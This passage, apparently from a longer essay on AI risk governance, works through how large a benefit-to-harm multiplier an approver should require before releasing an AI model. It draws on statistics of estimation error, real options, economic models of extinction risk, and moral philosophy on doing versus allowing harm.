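The weakness of this approach is that whoever sets the limit still has to decide how much harm to accept, which depends on what people get in return. If AI had no benefits, the right limit would be zero. Leaving benefits out of individual decisions is therefore easier to defend when a regulator has already considered them in setting the limit than when a developer chooses its own. It also works better for catastrophes than for ordinary harms. A trial can measure both the lives a medical model saves and the deaths it causes, so there is little reason to leave out the benefits.

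Some critics would stop development even at a multiplier of 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, a rule to halt whenever the risk exceeds the benefit would forbid building it, and raising the multiplier to 10 would change nothing. They disagree with Anthropic about the size of the harm, which the company rates as low for its current models.

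## Deriving a factor from error, delay and irreversible loss

When people disagree this much about the size of a harm, an approver can use that uncertainty to set the multiplier. Regulators have rarely done this. Locke suggested his figures at a public inquiry. Maritime regulators borrowed their ratio of benefit to risk from aviation because, according to Koessler and colleagues, aviation had good statistics and an excellent safety record.

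Uncertainty is nevertheless a recognised ground for gross disproportion. Jones-Lee and Aven's *ALARP* (2011), which aims to resolve the apparent conflict between ALARP and ordinary cost-benefit analysis, lists uncertainties among its key topics. RSSB's guidance, as quoted in TÜV Rheinland's *ALARP* (2018), states more directly that gross disproportion reflects the difficulty of predicting accidents and their consequences. If the true benefit of a guard rail could easily be three times the estimate, a company that spends that much may be paying no more than the rail is worth.

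### How wrong the estimates may be

Estimates of rare harms tend to be wrong by a multiple, such as three times too high or three times too low. Those two errors are the same size on a logarithmic scale, so the logarithm of the benefit-to-harm ratio is easier to work with. Let s be the standard deviation of the error in the natural logarithm of that ratio. If errors are typically threefold, s is ln 3, or 1.10, and about two-thirds of estimates fall between a third of the true ratio and three times it.

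If the errors follow a bell curve on this scale, 95% of them overstate the logarithm by less than 1.645 × s. An approver who wants 95% confidence that the benefits exceed the harm therefore needs:

*ln(estimated ratio) > 1.645 × s*

Taking exponentials of both sides gives the multiplier:

*k = exp(1.645 × s)*

For threefold errors, s is 1.10 and the multiplier is exp(1.645 × 1.10), or about 6. For tenfold errors, s is 2.30 and the multiplier is about 44. The medical AI model has a ratio of 7.5, so it passes if the errors are threefold and fails if they are tenfold.

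Errors in both the benefits and the harm contribute to s. If the errors are independent, s² is the sum of their squared standard deviations. Twofold errors in the benefits and threefold errors in the harm give an s of 1.30 and a multiplier of 8.5.

The same method works on a published range. Anthropic's figures for novel biological weapons implied a risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 1,000. If the range covers 90% of the possibilities, there is a 5% chance that the risk is above 1 in 50, so the multiplier for 95% confidence is 20. Multiplying the midpoint by 20 gives the high estimate, so a developer that multiplied the high estimate by 20 would count the uncertainty twice.

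The weak point in this derivation is the choice of 95% confidence. With threefold errors, the multiplier is only 2.5 at 80% confidence but 13 at 99%. An approver who insists on 95% turns down a model that has a 94% chance of doing more good than harm. That makes sense only if a wrong approval is much worse than a wrong refusal (about 19 times worse, if all wrong approvals are equally bad and all wrong refusals are too). With tenfold errors, the medical model fails the 95% test despite an 81% chance that it saves more people than it kills.

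An approver who only wants the fewest deaths on average can use a smaller factor, but it should often still be above 1. If the true harm is equally likely to be three times the estimate or a third of it, the average harm is 1.7 times the estimate. If the error instead follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is 1.8 times the estimate when one standard deviation is a factor of three, and 14 times when it is a factor of ten. This correction applies only when the developer reports its median estimate of the harm, because an average already includes it.

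### A sceptical starting point

So far we have assumed that the approver has no view about the model before seeing the developer's estimate. A sceptical approver might instead start by assuming that new models typically break even, with true ratios scattered around 1, and revise that view only as far as the estimate's reliability justifies.

Suppose the true ratios are scattered as widely as the errors, so that s describes both. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate and the starting assumption equal weight. Three steps lead to the multiplier:

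1. The best guess for the logarithm of the true ratio is halfway between the estimate and zero, or ½ × ln(estimated ratio).
2. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of s ÷ √2, because the approver now has two pieces of information instead of one.
3. For 95% confidence, ½ × ln(estimated ratio) must exceed 1.645 × s ÷ √2, so k = exp(1.645 × √2 × s), or exp(2.33 × s).

| Typical error | Average harm ÷ middle estimate | Multiplier for 95% confidence | With the sceptical starting point |
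|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Threefold | 1.8 | 6.1 | 13 |
| Fivefold | 3.7 | 14 | 42 |
| Tenfold | 14 | 44 | 212 |

With threefold errors, the medical model now fails. The sceptic's best guess for its true ratio of benefit to harm is √7.5, or about 2.7, and the sceptic gives it a 90% chance of doing more good than harm.

The multiplier depends as much on the starting point as on the errors. If comparable models have typically had a true ratio of 5 instead of 1, the multiplier falls from 13 to 2.6. An approver needs evidence about comparable models because without it they can get almost any multiplier by choosing the starting point.

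### Choosing the best of many estimates

One good reason to be sceptical of a developer's figures is that developers compare many versions of a model and submit for approval the one with the best figures. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if no estimate is biased.

Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero, and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the highest estimate then more often belongs to the best option. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their earlier calculations and reported that it shrinks more slowly than they had first thought. With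 true values one standard deviation apart, the corrected figure is 0.54 instead of 0.22.

If three versions all break even and the standard deviation of the errors in their estimated ratios is a factor of three, the best-looking version will typically appear to have a ratio of about 2.5 (3 to the power 0.85). *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that with 30 options, the estimate for the best-looking one is too high by about two standard deviations, so the best of 30 break-even versions would typically appear to have a ratio of 9. To keep the chance of approving such a version below 5%, the multiplier would have to be 10 for three versions and 25 for thirty.

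Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting every estimate by Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, also favours the hierarchical version of the method, which has the advantage of taking its starting point from the data. The analyst looks at how widely all 30 estimates are scattered. If the scatter is no wider than threefold errors alone would produce, there is no sign that any version is better than the rest, and the analyst pulls the winner's 9 back towards the group's average of 1.

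A simpler remedy is to test the winning version again on fresh data. The new estimate wasn't used in the selection, so it is as likely to be too low as too high, and the multiplier can go back to 6. But an outside approver has to know that the developer tried 30 versions, and the developer may not mention it.

### When any one developer can act

The same thing happens across an industry if each company decides for itself. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several well-meaning agents, each of whom can take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar problem of the auction winner, who may have paid too much, since everyone else thought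 the item was worth less.

Suppose five developers could each release the same kind of model, and its true ratio of lives saved to lives lost is one half. With threefold errors, a single developer has a 26% chance of estimating a ratio above 1. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.74⁵, or 78%. Each developer needs a multiplier of about 2.8 for the five together to be no more likely to release the model than one developer with a multiplier of 1.

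Sharing estimates would work better. The average of five independent estimates has a standard deviation of s ÷ √5, which cuts the multiplier for 95% confidence from 6.1 to 2.2. But developers rely on many of the same tests and are likely to make the same mistakes, so sharing would help less than that.

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which agents give weight to what the others would do. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without general approval have often done good, and notes that Bostrom's paper concedes that history does not clearly support the principle. The curse also applies to vetoes. If a developer's chief executive, board and outside reviewers can each veto a release, the most pessimistic of them decides, and a high multiplier at every stage would make the process more cautious than any of them intended.

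### Correcting for optimism

The last three subsections started from unbiased estimates, but people who propose projects tend to be too optimistic. HM Treasury requires officials to raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates at the outset. The size of the adjustment should come from comparing the organisation's forecasts for past projects with what happened.

For departments with no such record, HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives standard uplifts, based on the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald's study of large public projects. The starting uplift to capital costs is 24% for ordinary buildings, 66% for unusual civil engineering, and 200% for equipment and software development. These are multipliers of 1.24, 1.66 and 3.

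Officials can reduce the uplift as they manage the causes of overruns. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital has an estimated capital cost of £100 million, which the standard uplift of 51% raises to £151 million. After the managers hire experienced contractors, use a proven design and take other precautions, the uplift falls to 39% and the total to about £140 million, including the cost of those precautions. The Treasury wants someone independent to check the evidence before officials reduce the uplift.

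A multiplier for AI could work the same way, starting high and falling as a developer's forecasts prove accurate. If the developer's past forecasts of harm had on average been half of what happened, the approver would double the developer's next forecast. This is possible for wrong medical advice, which produces a record to check forecasts against, but no developer has a record of forecasting catastrophes.

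Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend an uplift even for shortfalls in ordinary benefits. The Treasury tells officials to calculate how far a project's benefits could fall before it stopped being worthwhile. The medical model's benefits could fall by 87%, or its harm could rise to 7.5 times its original level, before the model stopped doing more good than harm. The approver then has to judge how likely such a change is, which is easier to discuss with a developer than an abstract multiplier.

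### The value of waiting

An approver who can't undo a decision has another reason to want more than break-even. Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a medical model (the numbers that make it up), so that anyone can download it and nobody can recall it. The developer expects the release to cause 100 deaths. The model will save either 240 people or 40, with equal probability, and a year of study would show which.

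Releasing the model now saves 140 people on average and kills 100, a net gain of 40 lives. If the developer waits, it releases the model only if the higher figure is right. Waiting therefore gains 140 lives half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 70. This is better than releasing now, even though the ratio of lives saved to lives lost is already 1.4.

But if waiting a year forfeits a tenth of the benefits, the average gain from waiting falls to 58 lives, which is still more than the 40 from releasing at once. If waiting forfeits more than a quarter of the benefits, the developer should release the model at once.

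The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck worked out a general version in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. The estimated benefits, B, move up and down unpredictably, and the approver can act at any time but cannot reverse the decision. The irreversible harm, H, is fixed. Three rates matter:

- r, the interest rate at which the approver discounts the future
- d, the payout rate, which is the share of the benefits lost by waiting a year
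- σ, the volatility, which is how much the estimate of the benefits typically changes in a year

While the approver waits, the right to decide later has a value of A × B^b, where A is a constant. That value must grow at the interest rate on average, which requires b to be the positive solution of:

*½σ² × b(b − 1) + (r − d) × b = r*

Let B\* be the level of benefits at which the approver should stop waiting. At that point waiting and acting must be worth the same:

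*A × B\*^b = B\* − H*

The two values must also be changing at the same rate as B changes, since otherwise the approver would do better with a slightly higher or lower B\*:

*b × A × B\*^(b−1) = 1*

Multiplying this last equation by B\* ÷ b gives A × B\*^b = B\* ÷ b. Substituting that into the one before gives B\* ÷ b = B\* − H, and therefore:

*B\* = b ÷ (b − 1) × H*

So b ÷ (b − 1) is a benefit multiplier. If the interest and payout rates are both 4%, the term containing r − d is zero and b(b − 1) equals 0.08 ÷ σ². At 20% volatility, b(b − 1) is 2, so b and the multiplier are both 2. At 40% volatility, b(b − 1) is 0.5, so b is 1.37 and the multiplier is about 3.7.

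| Volatility | Multiplier at a 4% payout rate | Multiplier at a 20% payout rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.03 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 9.9 | 2.7 |

A multiplier of 10 therefore requires estimates that typically change by about 80% a year and benefits that shrink little with delay. The benefits of AI models rarely hold up that well. If a better model will replace the current one in about five years, each year of waiting loses roughly a fifth of the current model's benefits, and the multiplier is only 2.7 even if estimates change by 80% a year.

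HM Treasury recommends this kind of analysis, which it calls real options analysis, for projects that are very uncertain or difficult to reverse. It also warns that the probabilities involved can make the results look more accurate than they are.

### When waiting is no help

If nobody learns anything during the delay, the volatility is zero and, with equal interest and payout rates, the multiplier falls to 1. If the developer in the example waited a year and the study was inconclusive, it would give up 14 lives for nothing. A regulator that asks for a delay should be able to name the evidence it expects to get in that time.

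The argument also fails for a model that a hospital can stop using at any time. Using it for a year kills 20 people, and delaying it for a year leaves 150 to die. Both sets of deaths are permanent, so irreversibility alone doesn't favour waiting.

The argument reverses when the only way to learn is to use the technology, as with self-driving cars. Suppose a small trial of a new model would kill two more people than it saved, but had a 1-in-4 chance of showing that the model could save a net 130 lives a year. The expected gain is 32.5 lives in the first year alone, against a net loss of two in the trial. An approver should accept the trial even though the trial's own ratio of benefit to harm is below 1, as long as the participants agree and the harm cannot spread beyond the trial. A pathogen or a published set of model weights would not meet that last condition.

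### Growth against extinction

Human extinction is the most extreme irreversible loss, and nobody would be left to learn from it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth.

In Jones's simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. People should keep using the AI until this ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. At a 1% risk that threshold is 10, so they should start. At a 2% risk it is 5, which is already below six, so they should never switch the AI on.

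How long they should continue depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar halves if γ is 1, falls to a quarter if γ is 2, and falls to an eighth if γ is 3. With a γ of 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction in return for consumption 55 times as high. With a γ of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when the cumulative risk of extinction reaches 4%.

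Jones's fuller model has a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the AI, and allows for AI also helping them live longer. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. "Unlimited consumption" is an extreme case in which AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
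| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, the benefit from extra wealth has a ceiling. With a γ of 2 or 3, growth of 10% a year soon brings people close to that ceiling, so even infinite wealth would justify only a slightly larger risk than that growth does. The benefit from longer lives has no such ceiling, because it is measured in the same units as the loss.

HM Treasury uses 1.3 for the same quantity when it compares gains to rich and poor households. In Jones's equation, 1.3 gives a maximum risk of about 15% with growth alone, three times the figure for a γ of 2. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same kind of utility function, warns against relying on such results. These results use one number to describe both how a person feels about income and how much risk of extinction humanity should accept.

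Jones compares expected welfare with and without AI, which amounts to a multiplier of 1. The acceptable risk is still low because each addition to wealth improves welfare less than the last. If harm is the probability of extinction multiplied by everything people would lose, requiring benefits to be at least k times the harm divides the acceptable risk by k. A multiplier of 10 would lower the limit from 4.9% to 0.49%.

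Jones calls some of his inputs "completely made up" and doesn't offer the results as a policy. In his model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people disagree, and that their view could lead to stricter limits. Poorer people have more to gain from growth and would rationally accept larger risks than richer people, so no single limit would suit everyone.

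### Why no multiplier is stable

A model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction has an expected harm of about 8,000 deaths, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. If it also prevents 100,000 deaths, the ratio of benefit to harm is 12.5 and the model passes at a multiplier of 10. Now suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with about 130 million births a year. Counting those people raises the expected harm to 130 million lives and lowers the ratio to less than 0.001. This assumption changes the ratio by a factor of about 16,000, which makes the choice of a multiplier between 2 and 10 insignificant by comparison. If humanity would otherwise last forever, the expected harm is infinite and no finite benefit is enough to pass.

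The benefits can also grow without limit. If the same model lowered the chance of extinction from pandemics by three in a million, the ratio would approach 3 as the assumed future got longer. The model's other effects would barely change the ratio, and the decision would depend on two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

Jones's model shows the same instability. With unlimited consumption and a γ of 2, he lowered the discount rate so that future people counted for more. When death rates stayed the same, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. When death rates were halved, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. Readers who care about future generations could therefore use the model to reject almost any risk or to accept almost any, depending on what they assume about death rates.

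Very small risk estimates have a further problem, which no multiplier can fix. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a safety argument may itself be wrong. With A standing for "the argument is sound" and X for the disaster:

*P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)*

Suppose a developer argues that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk from an unsound argument alone is one in 10 million, or 100 times the developer's figure. Multiplying the developer's figure by 10 would cover only a tenth of that risk. The paper applied this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. To keep the expected deaths from an unsound safety argument below one, the chance that the argument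 was unsound multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it was had to be below about 1.5 in 10 billion.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if there is any chance of an existential catastrophe, the severity in an ordinary risk assessment appears infinite. To avoid this problem, it proposes ALARP, which would let a developer deploy a model once the cost of further precautions was grossly disproportionate to their benefit. This works only if someone has already put a finite value on extinction. If the loss is infinite, so is the value of any precaution that makes it slightly less likely, and no cost is disproportionate.

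Even with a disproportion factor of 1, the cost test justifies a great deal of precaution when it counts only people alive today and gives their lives a finite value. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than a year of GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that value could justify spending 5% of GDP annually, depending on how well the spending reduced the risk. In most of the scenarios Jones considered, at least 1% of GDP a year was justified.

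A limit on the probability of extinction is therefore more workable than a ratio. Someone still has to choose the limit, but an approver can apply it without estimating how many people will ever live.

### Combining the grounds

Multiplying the factors from these arguments together is wrong because their grounds overlap, much as a factor of 10 overlaps with the cautious estimates to which companies already apply it. Factors of 6 for error, 3 for optimism and 3.7 for irreversibility would give a product of about 67, which would rule out nearly everything.

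Independent errors partly cancel out. If estimates of an AI model's number of users and its error rate are each uncertain by a factor of 3, the combined s is 1.10 × √2, or 1.55, and the multiplier is 13. Multiplying the two separate multipliers of 6.1 would wrongly give 37. With three such errors, the correct multiplier is 23, not the 226 obtained by multiplying all three.

The sceptical starting point and the correction for the optimizer's curse address the same problem, so an approver should use only one. The option value overlaps with the allowance for error when both come from doubt about the same benefits. The 95% rule penalises a model for what the approver doesn't yet know, and the multiplier for waiting penalises it again because the approver could find out more. Using the larger of the two penalties is safer than ignoring either and far less arbitrary than multiplying them.

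Optimism is different because it shifts all the estimates, while the allowance for error covers the scatter that remains. An approver may adjust for both, but must correct for optimism first. Suppose records show that the medical model's developer forecasts, on average, half the harm that occurs, and that the results scatter twofold around that average. Bias and scatter together make its forecasts typically wrong by a factor of 2.7, which calls for a multiplier of 5. The approver first doubles the 20 deaths to 40, which lowers the ratio from 7.5 to 3.75. Only the scatter is left, so the right multiplier is 3.1 and the model passes. If the approver corrected the forecast but kept the multiplier of 5, the model would fail because the bias was counted twice.

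## Whether causing harm is worse than withholding a benefit

Suppose an approver knew for certain that the medical AI model would kill 20 people a year and save 150. Every factor that allows for error, optimism or the value of waiting to learn more would then fall to 1. Anyone who still wanted a multiplier of 3 or 10 would need a moral reason, and the usual one is that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone.

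### The case for a factor of 1

Consequentialists judge an act only by its results, and 130 more people survive with the model, so they accept it. The essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* argues that the difference between causing and allowing harm doesn't matter, in the right way, to the people who may be harmed. A patient who dies for lack of the model loses as much as one who dies from its advice.

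Kacper Kowalczyk's paper *People in Suitcases*, summarised in the blog post *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, adds a harder case. Opponents of consequentialism usually say that it is wrong to push one person off a bridge to stop a train from killing two others. In Kowalczyk's case, all three people are inside closed suitcases, one on the bridge and two on the track, and nobody knows who is where. Each person has a 2-in-3 chance of dying without the push and a 1-in-3 chance with it. All three would presumably want the push, so a rule against it protects nobody's interests.

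This is a strong argument for a factor of 1 when everyone shares the danger and the benefit. It is weaker when people know which position they are in, because the person on the bridge then has no reason to agree. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that if only the total matters, a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another. On that view, exposing a stranger to danger is also no worse than exposing oneself.

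### Killing and letting die

The British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide. The only road is narrow, and a woman walking on it can't get out of the way in time. Most people think it would be wrong for the driver to run her over. Yet few object to leaving one person to drown in order to save two others.

The common explanation is that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it. In *The paralysis argument*, the philosophers MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) agree with Shelly Kagan that this is incomplete. A driver who runs the woman over also actively saves five people, so the reasons against harming must also be stronger than the reasons for benefiting. A benefit multiplier depends on this second asymmetry, because launching the medical model kills some people and saves others.

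James Rachels attacked the distinction in 1975 with two cases, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, even though he only allowed the death.

Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns what it takes to justify an act, and that neither man has any justification. He compared the distinction to the right to keep people out of one's home. The police can override that right more easily than a neighbour can, but an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an unjustified break-in by a neighbour.

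Quinn also explained why killing should be harder to justify. If others may kill a person whenever they stand to gain more than that person loses, the person's own wishes never affect whether the killing is allowed. In that case, he argued, people's bodies belong to the community and not to themselves. This is an argument against a factor of exactly 1, but it doesn't support any particular higher number, because even a factor of 1.1 would give a person's refusal some weight.

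Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn's reasoning could equally support special protection for the upper half of the body. Fiona Woollard tried to fill this gap in his reasoning by arguing that, to own something, people need protection from others who would damage it and from demands that they use it for others' sake. A rule against doing harm protects them from the damage, and permission to allow harm protects them from the demands.

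These arguments apply only if the developer counts as causing the 20 deaths. When a doctor follows the model's wrong dosing advice, or a criminal uses its instructions to poison someone, another person acts last. Quinn suggested that the distinction might not cover harm that is more directly traceable to someone else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen disagree. They think an arms trader should refuse to supply a brutal dictator even if a competitor will make the sale. Woollard thinks the answer for people who design machines depends partly on norms that society has yet to establish.

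The arms trader example also matters for marginal risk, since his refusal makes no difference to the dictator's victims. In the earlier example, an equally good rival would have killed 12 of the 20 people if the developer had stayed out of the market. On this reasoning, the developer is still responsible for all 20 deaths. But it can count only the 60 people the rival wouldn't have saved, not all 150 rescues, because saving people oneself is, MacAskill and Mogensen argue, no better than letting someone else save them. This lowers the ratio from 7.5 to 3. HSE's single-baseline rule would forbid this comparison, but someone who thinks causing harm is especially bad has a reason to make it.

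### Where to put the threshold

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best results. An absolute version of this view would forbid torturing one innocent person to save a million from a hidden nuclear bomb, which many people find absurd. Threshold deontologists let the consequences decide once enough is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* distinguishes two versions. With B for the deaths prevented, H for the deaths caused and T for a fixed number of lives, they can be written as:

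*Fixed threshold: causing the harm is permissible only if B > T.*

*Sliding scale: causing the harm is permissible only if B > k × H.*

If the threshold T is 1,000, the medical model fails even if a redesign cuts the deaths it causes to one. A model that saves 1,500 people passes even if it kills 1,400, because only the net result counts above the threshold. The sliding scale is more sensible for technology and is identical to the benefit test. It may be equivalent to a form of consequentialism in which people give extra weight to harm they personally cause, an idea the encyclopedia traces to Amartya Sen. With a multiplier of 10, each death the model causes counts as ten.

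The main objection is that nobody can justify setting the threshold at one number rather than another. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander considers thresholds a desperate addition to deontology, with no basis in the theory they are meant to rescue. Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, replies that this objection depends on a more basic question about deontology. Cook defends thresholds against the charge of arbitrariness in a thesis on moderate deontology, another name for threshold deontology. Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina's *Law, Economics, and Morality* proposes writing thresholds as mathematical functions, which makes the assumptions explicit, but someone still has to supply the numbers. No derivation of a particular value has won general acceptance.

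Alexander also pointed out an odd result just below the threshold. If the threshold is 1,000 lives and 1,000 people are in danger, someone could put one more person in danger, then kill an innocent person to save all 1,001. The medical model has a similar problem. With a multiplier of 10, it must prevent more than 200 deaths, and it falls 51 short. If 51 more patients caught a fatal disease that the model could cure, launching it would become permissible.

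It is also unclear how to judge an addition to a project that already passes the threshold. Suppose a better model prevents 250 deaths and causes 20, a ratio of 12.5. A new feature would prevent two more deaths and cause one more. If the required multiplier is 10, the model with the feature would still pass, with a ratio of 12, but the feature alone would fail, with a ratio of 2.

The lack of an exact number doesn't by itself rule out using a multiplier. Nobody can prove that the voting age should be 18, but 5 and 50 are clearly wrong. A bigger problem is that people's judgements about similar cases imply different multipliers. Most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs, which implies a multiplier of at least 5. Most also think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, which implies a multiplier below 5.

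One explanation is that the surgeon uses the victim. The five patients need the victim's organs, while the five workers would survive if the sixth did not exist. The 150 people whom the medical model saves would also survive if the other 20 did not exist. If using people is the only special wrong, the model needs no multiplier above 1. The case would be different if the developer had secretly tested dangerous doses on 20 patients to find the treatments that saved the 150. But under this explanation, Foot's driver would also be allowed to run the woman over, since he doesn't need her body to save the five.

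### When the harm is only a risk

In Foot's example somebody certainly dies, whereas the medical model might give each of 20 million people a one-in-a-million risk of death. An absolute ban on killing is little help in deciding whether to accept that risk, because it would forbid driving if it covered every risk of death and would almost never apply if it covered only certain death.

Ignoring every risk below some cut-off doesn't work either. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a button that gives whoever presses it a modest benefit, with a chance just below the cut-off of killing one person. Anyone about to press it should reconsider if they learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead, but the cut-off would ignore both risks. Multiplying the expected deaths by k avoids this problem, but treats 20 million tiny risks that add up to 20 expected deaths exactly like 20 certain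 deaths.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson considers each person separately. He holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. That right may be overridden only if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. If the 20 million people are the model's users, the model can meet this condition because it makes each of them safer on balance. If they are bystanders who gain nothing, it doesn't meet the condition, even if it saves 15,000 patients.

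Whether bystanders benefit from a risky activity depends largely on how broadly we define the system. Pedestrians gain nothing from one stranger's drive to work but gain from living where people can drive. Bystanders might likewise gain from medical AI in general, even if a particular model never helps them.

Contractualists ask what people could justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People could object based on what happens to them in the end (ex post) or on their prospects beforehand (ex ante). *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents this choice as a dilemma. Roads are hard to justify at all ex post, because a person killed on the road has a much stronger objection than anyone who merely arrives late. If objections are instead judged ex ante, it is unclear how contractualism differs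 from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante version. MacAskill and Mogensen test this kind of view with an example from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose AI will run over a pedestrian whenever that is needed to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's prospects. Most people would probably still object. One reply is that the AI stands in for a human driver, who would not be allowed to do this. But MacAskill and Mogensen think the purchase would be wrong even in a world where every vehicle had to drive itself. The case is less troubling for the medical model, which gives wrong advice by mistake rather than choosing victims.

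Suikkanen objects in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that the ex ante version also makes irrelevant information about people's identity morally important. Suppose a blood test could show which 20 users the model's advice would kill. Before the test, every user has good prospects and nobody can reasonably object to the launch. Afterwards, 20 people face certain death and have an overwhelming objection. A developer that wanted to launch would therefore have a reason not to run the test, even though the results would let it warn those 20 people. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live with.

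*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the victims of a useful but risky practice should be compensated. On that view, if good prospects fully justified the launch, the victims have no new complaint when they turn out to be unlucky. Yet most people would think the developer owes the 20 families something. At the road-death value, compensating them all would cost about £48 million a year, or £2.40 for each of the 20 million users.

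### Whether the asymmetry would forbid everything

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a strong rule against causing harm would prevent people from doing almost anything. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. Some of them may conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born and goes on to delay other people. Over the centuries, the drive leads to many fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and prevents about as many others.

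They compare this to rolling a pair of enchanted dice that will either save a life or kill someone, with no reason to expect one result more than the other. Whoever rolls them gets $1. People who give extra weight to causing harm should refuse to roll and, by the same reasoning, refuse to drive. If they sit still at home, they seem merely to allow the deaths that follow.

The argument works even if harms count only slightly more than benefits. Suppose the medical model's launch would eventually cause 10,000 unforeseeable deaths and prevent 10,000 others. The ratio of benefit to harm would fall from 7.5 to about 1.01 (10,150 ÷ 10,020), so the model would fail at a multiplier of 1.02.

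Rather than recommend inaction, MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that opponents of consequentialism must either revise the asymmetries or accept a very demanding duty to improve the far future. The intended benefits of doing so might be large enough to compete with the unforeseeable harms.

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* replies that people must stay still only if the extra weight given to harms exceeds the actual ratio of benefit to harm. If the people who exist because of an act enjoy benefits worth 20 times the harms, the act is acceptable even when harms are multiplied by 10. This requires counting the good things in their lives as benefits of the act, along with the accidents it prevents. The essay also notes that having a child has the same kind of unforeseeable effects, yet most deontologists think it permissible. Working for the far future would not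 avoid the problem, since a longer future also contains more harm.

Charlotte Unruh's *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) proposes a narrower rule. If an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm in advance, causing harm is no worse than allowing it. A trip to the supermarket doesn't make any particular person in the year 2200 more likely to die, so any deaths it unforeseeably causes get no extra weight. Poisoning instructions do increase bystanders' risk, so the deaths they cause still get extra weight. MacAskill and Mogensen had already rejected a similar idea because of Kamm's ambulance case, which involves deliberately running someone over, but a shopping trip is much less like that.

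Unruh's rule is the best of these replies for anyone who wants a benefit multiplier, because it applies the multiplier only to harms that a developer could in principle assess before launch.

### Moral insight or omission bias

Psychologists have suggested that the asymmetry is often a mistake. Ritov and Baron reported in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990) that people were reluctant to vaccinate an imaginary child if the vaccine itself could kill, even when the disease was much more likely to kill. They were even more reluctant when told that only children in a certain risk group could die from the vaccine, although the overall risk was the same and no test for the group was available. Ritov and Baron attributed the reluctance to omission bias, the habit of treating harmful acts as worse than harmful omissions even where the difference is irrelevant.

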